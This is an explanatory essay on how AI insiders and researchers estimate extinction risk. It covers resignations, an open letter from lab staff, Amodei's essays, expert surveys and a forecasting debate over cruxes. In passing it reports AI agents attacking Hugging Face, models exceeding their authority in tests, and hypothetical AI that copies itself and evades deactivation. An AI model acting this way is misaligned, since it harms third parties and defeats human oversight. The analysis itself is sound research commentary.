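People who worry about extinction have more reason than others to take jobs in AI safety. Safety teams would therefore contain many worried people even if the work itself never alarmed anyone. Resignations have the opposite effect. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* lists several people who left before Coxon. Jan Leike and Kokotajlo quit OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic this year with a warning that "the world is in peril". Each such departure makes the staff who remain look calmer. (Not every resignation is about extinction, however. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon.)

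Worried people also move between companies. Leike now works at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI for similar reasons. If the most anxious researchers gather at one company, agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement across the whole industry.

Public statements can also make worry look more common among insiders than it is. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are seriously worried about extinction. If 5% of the worried researchers say so publicly and 0.5% of the others publicly disagree, the public hears from ten who are worried and four who are not. Worried researchers are 20% of the staff but 71% of those who speak publicly. Someone who thinks extinction is a silly idea has little reason to write a thread about it, and journalists have little reason to report the thread. After Coxon's posts, the news site Zeteo made a list of nine AI experts,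 but such lists can include only people who have spoken up.

Contracts and money can keep worried staff quiet. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (The Hill). Six of them signed anonymously. Employees with unvested shares also have a reason to say nothing until the shares vest. Hubinger and Marks have since stated their fears openly while employed at Anthropic, so employees there can evidently voice an opinion, but publishing an internal document that supports it may be much harder.

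Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so the number of frightened posts is a poor guide to how many staff are frightened. The BBC partly corrected for this by seeking out people who had kept quiet, but its sample still wasn't random, since the article was about sceptics.

The fact that insiders keep working on AI is weak evidence that they are unworried, and even weaker evidence that they are right to be. Sceptics sometimes argue that insiders would stop building AI if they really believed in the danger. Hooker asks why Altman and Amodei, who control the technology, don't act on their worries in their daily work. NDTV's article on the race gives three reasons why someone might believe in the danger and carry on. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, that nobody can make advanced AI safe without building it, or that a less careful rival would get there first. Any of these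 could be a rationalisation. But a safety researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance of disaster, and that their own work lowers it slightly, is behaving consistently by staying.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter avoids some of these problems because far more people signed it than posted in September. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief science officer. Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned.

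thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. In other words, the signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down later if they have to. NDTV described the letter as a call for a slowdown, which it is not.

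The letter doesn't use the word "extinction" or give a probability for it. Its strongest warning is of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks it was deliberately vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares criticised the letter for understating the danger. He would have replaced its opening remark that a better future "is not guaranteed" with a statement that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation.

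The signatories' comments differ widely, so not all 1,324 can be counted as supporters of Hubinger's estimate. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely. Hadfield doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, considers it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people when nobody knows how to control them.

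The signatories are also a minority. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask worked out the share of each company's staff that had signed:

| Company | Share that signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The headcounts include people who don't work on AI models, and some employees who would have agreed with the letter may never have seen it, so these shares are not estimates of how many employees are worried. The gap between the companies fits the idea that worried people gather at Anthropic, but could also mean that the organisers had more friends there. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and a much larger share of the famous names signed.

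Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Signing was therefore not an act of rebellion, though 267 of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous. Management's involvement makes the letter less useful as independent testimony from staff but more useful as evidence about competition, because some of the people who run the companies signed a statement that no company can easily slow down alone.

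### Amodei's essays

The letter had asked for the means to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He begins with the risks of losing control of AI, of criminals using it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption, without mentioning extinction or giving a probability. His well-known 25% estimate is older and covers more than extinction.

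He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment. He also warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is a better kind of insider forecast than a probability of extinction, because it concerns hacking by AI, which his company studies closely, and people can check in September 2027 how accurate it was. However, he said only that the damage "could" happen, so the forecast would not be clearly wrong if it didn't.

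He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, rather than on a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it, and has to believe it because otherwise he couldn't justify racing to build superintelligence. Amodei may be right that good choices would make the risk very small, but Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Amodei's company, has admitted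 that the company doesn't yet know which choices those are for superintelligence.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders now know a good deal about what happens inside these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long reports on their models' break-ins, and they issue system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. A careful reader of these has most of the evidence that Coxon cited in his interviews. The companies still withhold their unreleased models, nearly all their raw transcripts, their internal arguments about what to release, and the passages they redact from published reports.

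Some of this could change a careful reader's estimate. Private tests showing that successive models break their limits more often would be important evidence about misalignment. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment is about why research has sped up, so it could change expectations of when superintelligence will arrive. But a company's files are unlikely to show whether everyone would die afterwards.

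Companies could publish much more without giving away how to build their models. They could report how often each new model, released or not, exceeds its authority in a standard set of tests, and which safety methods have failed. An employee who alleges recklessness could help by giving a date, a decision and the warning that managers overruled, even without the documents Forlini asked for.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The January break-in is a good argument for the idea, since Anthropic found it only because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. Evaluators could also say things in public that an employee's contract might forbid.

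The evaluators' independence matters because an evaluator who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be gentle with it, and one the company can dismiss has a stronger reason. Anthropic has chosen evaluators from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would tell the BBC when outside evaluators would start, according to Mesazhi. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a separate letter asking for evaluators who are truly independent of the companies.

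Companies can also refuse outside testing. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. As long as a company can refuse, the public will learn mostly what it chooses to disclose.

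## What do surveys of experts show?

Public statements by insiders don't show how common their views are, because those insiders chose to speak. In a survey, members of a defined group get the same question, though they still choose whether to reply. Their answers also depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

### Asking people who publish AI research

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, from October 2023. The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published under the same title in October 2025, gives more detail. The group tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had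 working addresses for 18,459 people, offered each of them $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

Each respondent saw one of three questions about catastrophe. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The second gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third limited the basic version to the next 100 years.

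| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People who saw the question in the second row gave higher answers than people who saw the one in the first, and the same thing happened in 2022. Their answers should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause the catastrophe. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, or some respondents may have thought they should assume that people had already lost control.

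The deadline made much less difference. Either respondents think most of the danger will come within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A respondent who expected AI to take over but leave everyone alive could truthfully have answered 50%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarises the headlines of January 2024 as reporting a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". Those headlines therefore overstated the respondents' answers.

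Grace and her colleagues also asked all participants a broader question. Participants had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to assign some probability to the good outcomes may have restrained people who would otherwise have given very high numbers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

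### How one set of answers gives both 5% and 14%

The version with the 100-year deadline had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. To see how both can be true, imagine that only 11 researchers had replied, with these percentages:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 70

The median is the sixth of the 11 answers, which is 5%. The mean is their total, 154, divided by 11, which is 14%. The 70% answer makes up nearly half of that total. If that researcher had said 30% instead, the mean would have fallen to about 10%, but the median would still have been 5%.

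The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean also reflects how worried the most worried respondents are, and it is the figure to use for someone who trusts every respondent equally and has to bet on the outcome. Journalists can accurately report either, so "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 14%" can describe the same survey.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the basic question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.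 Medians can exaggerate changes because people tend to type round numbers.

If one of the two researchers who said 5% in the invented example had said 10%, the median would have doubled to 10%, but the mean would have risen by less than half a percentage point. Across the three wordings, about 47% of AI Impacts' respondents answered 10% or more in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024. Once that share passed half, the median had to be at least 10%. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median makes the change look much bigger than it was.

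AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results appeared, so their answers can't reflect the incidents of 2026 or METR's findings about the speed of AI research. Only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ, and the groups who answered them may not be comparable.

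### Superforecasters, safety leaders and other groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various dangers to humanity and then tried to change each other's minds, with little success. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, the AI experts 3%, experts on nuclear and biological dangers 2%, and 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole 4.75%.

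The tournament's AI experts and AI Impacts' respondents may agree more closely than a comparison of 3% with 5% implies, because the experts' 3% was for extinction alone, while the respondents' 5% included disempowerment. The superforecasters were much less worried than the AI experts, but the groups were small and the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the median is 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, so the two overlap slightly.

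News reports don't always mention that the groups disagreed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which was the AI experts' median, and omits the superforecasters' much lower forecast.

The highest figures come from people who work on these dangers full time. In February 2026, organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer was 5% and the highest 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include nuclear war and pandemics. They also cover permanent disempowerment without extinction, and one respondent saw a significant chance of that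 but put extinction itself below 10%. Hardly anyone who considers these dangers negligible would probably have attended, so the poll can't show whether the specialists' level of concern is justified.

In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% gave existential risk as their main worry when they could name any worry they liked, Portfolio reports. This is compatible with AI Impacts' figures, since a person can put a 10% chance on a distant disaster and still think first of a problem that already exists. AI Impacts' respondents showed the same priorities in the 2024 round, when 83% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

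The most alarming near-term result comes from a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had them rate 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. According to IDM, the panel judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack with large enough losses would qualify even if nobody died.

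| Group | Date | Answers | Response rate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 1,321 | 15% | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers | Oct 2023 | 655 | 15% | the same, within 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Published AI researchers | Dec 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | 10% | the same, no deadline | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
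| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | none given | AI causes extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | part of a group of 59 | none given | AI causes extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Existential-risk specialists in the tournament | 2022 | 15 | none given | AI causes extinction by 2100 | median 4.75% |
| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | 59 | none given | extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |
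| AI researchers | by Oct 2026 | over 4,000 | none given | free choice of main worry | 3% named existential risk |
| International panel | late 2025 | 272 | none given | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage by 2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Did respondents think before they typed?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. Some researchers also suspect that funding influenced the survey. AI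 Impacts has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

The results seem to weaken one of Dietterich's complaints, that some questions made respondents assume machines will eventually outperform people at every task. The mean answer to the question with that assumption was 9%, lower than for any of the three questions without it.

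His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely but can't rule it out has to enter a number, and 5% comes to mind more readily than 0.01%. The tournament's organisers found that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates gave far lower answers when they saw the odds of other rare events for comparison. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar might affect their own respondents, but expect quantitative training to make them less suggestible. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. This is some evidence that the high numbers don't come from carelessness, though people who were already worried have probably thought about the subject more.

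Other answers suggest that many researchers don't hold their estimates very firmly. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2024, as many respondents preferred faster progress as slower. Someone who had worked out a 10% chance of losing humanity's future would usually want slower progress, unless they thought that speed made no difference or that the benefits were worth the risk. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which suggests that many are concerned even if their estimates are rough.

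Researchers may also sound more sceptical when asked a yes-or-no question. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who replied, 64% disagreed. Some of them might still have given a probability of 2% or 5% if asked for one.

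Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She pointed out that she has written about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. A better defence is that another team got a broadly similar answer. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the question about good and bad outcomes to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. That is lower than AI Impacts' 5% but 200 times LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%.

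### Does skill in machine learning help?

Grace and colleagues concede that people who build AI systems aren't necessarily good forecasters, even though they should know more than most about what such systems can do, and the survey results show why. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation they gave 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. For the first milestone, respondents given years and asked for probabilities put the even chance 34 years away, while those given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

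Some of the forecasts already look too slow. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. By November 2026, Christiano was alarmed at how well AI had begun to do at mathematical research. If researchers underestimate how fast AI is progressing, they may also underestimate how soon it could become dangerous.

Superforecasters have the opposite weakness, since they usually know less about AI. Nobody has shown whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting is more useful for a question about 2100. According to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute now asks experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. The results should show which group best understands the pace of AI.

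### How widespread is the worry?

AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers had a 15% response rate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspects that junior people and those keen to make their voices heard are more likely to reply. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have given different answers.

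Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by comparing random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Mitchell was right about seniority, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average. But senior and junior respondents gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes, so the shortage of senior researchers probably didn't change the result much. The invitations said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier rounds. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so most respondents can't have been committed campaigners.

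These checks can't detect every difference in opinion. Dietterich would presumably have lowered the average if he had taken part. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 round probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Including more of their staff might have raised the average, given the fears that some of them describe.

Even on the most sceptical assumption about the missing replies, concern extends well beyond a few campaigners and former employees. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the basic question gave a 10% chance or more. If all the respondents would have answered in the same way, and every researcher who ignored the invitation would have given less than 10%, about 7% of the people AI Impacts reached, or roughly 1,300 published AI researchers, would still have been at 10% or above. The true share is almost certainly much higher,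 since it is hard to believe that nobody who skipped the survey was worried.

Near certainty is rare, however. In 2023 only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. At the 2026 summit, where nearly everyone had reason to be worried, half of the respondents gave 25% or less. The 95 to 99% odds that Alexander attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore unusual even among specialists. LeCun's estimate is unusually low, since the superforecasters' median is nearly 40 times his upper limit.

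Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters'. Some of that gap exists because the leaders were asked about a broader event, but the AI experts and the superforecasters in the tournament answered an identical question and still differed by a factor of eight. Averaging all the groups wouldn't help, because the result would depend on how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

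None of these polls measures support for Hubinger's forecast of extinction within ten years. The researchers who answered 10% or more in 2023 were estimating the risk over a century or with no deadline, and they could count disempowerment as well as extinction. Many of them might put the chance of extinction by 2036 far below 10%.

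## Why does the disagreement survive argument?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to debate each other for eight weeks. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

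In the Institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, forecasters had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts persuaded the other group much. Critics thought the arguments hadn't had a fair chance. One participant noticed that teams exchanged fewer messages as the months went by, and another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander suspected that many participants were hearing the case for extinction for the first time, while also dealing with a dozen other questions. The 2023 study was partly a test of these explanations.

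### Eleven against eleven

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. Most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk.

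Every participant forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably well off wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
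|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

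The participants understood each other at least well enough to repeat the arguments. When the Institute asked everyone for the three best points on each side, the two groups gave largely the same lists. Both knew the sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the evidence is mostly theoretical. Both also knew that the concerned group pointed to fast progress, the unsolved problem of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. People can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, another month of explanation seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

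The Institute also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. RAND's point about scattered survivors, such as people on remote islands, therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

The participants and the Institute's staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk, whether that brought the two sides closer together or moved them further apart. They tried out 33 in ten-minute forecasts and spent an hour on each of four. For every question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer were "yes". The Institute then calculated how their estimates should change if the answer were "no".

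A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If seeing that happen would raise her estimate to 28%, not seeing it must lower her estimate to about 15.7%, because the weighted average has to be 20%. The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Somebody who says 0.1% today can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later exceed 1%.

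The crux that was expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Yet even this question would settle little between two typical participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would stay near 0.2%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it is no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both thought "no" more likely, so the gap should shrink on average, but only by about one point.

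According to Rosenberg and colleagues, any single question about the years to 2030 explained roughly 5 to 10% of the disagreement. They didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, so a run of bad events could have a larger effect than that.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. The two groups in 2023 frequently didn't, as these medians show:

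| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| An AI system, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 10% | 0.21% | 30% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
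| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

The groups expected different things by 2030, but agreeing on those things would hardly have narrowed their disagreement about the risk. If METR found dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Some popular topics of debate, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth to 4% a year, made no difference to the median member of either group.

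Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. A yes would cut the median concerned estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic found the question uninformative. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median probability of extinction to 5% or more. Participants presumably thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, those people had probably seen something important. But neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to draw that conclusion about its members.

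They also disagreed about what some events would mean. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no net effect. Some argued that such growth would show people could control very powerful AI, while others argued that AI useful enough to cause it would be dangerous. The concerned participants were split almost evenly.

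The exact figures don't deserve much weight. When the concerned group spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median estimate of catastrophe was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than if the incidents didn't happen. Most of them also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet policy was the main reason members gave for lowering them during the study. People seem bad at predicting what will change their minds, so real events could change their estimates more than the cruxes imply.

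### Sooner or later

The two groups were much closer on some questions about the long run. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The Institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

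| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a median, so the columns don't add up.)

The groups came closest to agreeing on how dangerous AI is in the last row, but that row includes futures in which people are miserable rather than dead, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. They were much further apart on extinction by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by then, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%.

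The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. Although the sceptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, they thought it would take much longer to replace humans in this role because many awkward but important tasks would still need people and robots would lag far behind software. They also thought there was a 20% chance that people would build AI this capable but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

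Faster progress in AI should therefore worry these sceptics less than one might expect. They already accepted that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and they predicted that most of the delay would come after that. The rapid gains of 2026 make an early arrival more likely, but evidence about robots, or about how much power people hand over to AI, would test the sceptics' view more directly.

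The two groups also disagreed about AI's aims. The sceptics argued that AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which would require anyone's death. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligence would seek our extinction at 15% and thought some fellow sceptics would find this high. The concerned group replied that an AI system with almost any goal could use the resources people live on. Both groups were counting possible goals, as in the arguments that Belrose and Pope criticise, but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about which goals are dangerous.

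### Which claim is extraordinary?

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into four types: definitional, factual, causal and moral. The Institute had removed most of the definitional disagreement by specifying what counted as a catastrophe. Moral differences don't seem to explain much either, since many sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way as to a 25% chance. The remaining disagreement is mainly about facts and causes, and both depend on how people reason about events that have never happened.

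Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that we will all die this century, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent, because many large animals died out after people reached their continents. A concerned participant called these two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Someone who assumes success by default multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go wrong, as Carlsmith did, while someone who assumes failure multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right.

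Neither comparison is as strong as its supporters need it to be. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species, but no superintelligence existed during that time. The animal comparison involves a more intelligent newcomer, but many species have survived us, and the participant who looked into how many had died out became less worried.

People who start with different estimates can also remain far apart after seeing a good deal of the same evidence, even if nobody is stubborn. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worrier at 25% see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the worrier to about 77%. They interpreted the evidence identically, but they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25. To reach the worrier's original 25%, the sceptic would need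 evidence more than 300 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Eight weeks of conversation couldn't supply evidence that strong, because both sides mostly discussed facts they already had.

### Are the optimists just less informed?

The Institute's sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments for danger, but many people who work on AI have never looked at them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading conference, and about 10% replied.

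The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought that future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the second, people who thought that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Some people held opinions from both clusters. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

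People who knew less about AI safety were also less worried. Field asked about several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Of the respondents, 21% said they knew this term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, according to a table in the paper, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, so the 21% given in the abstract is too low.

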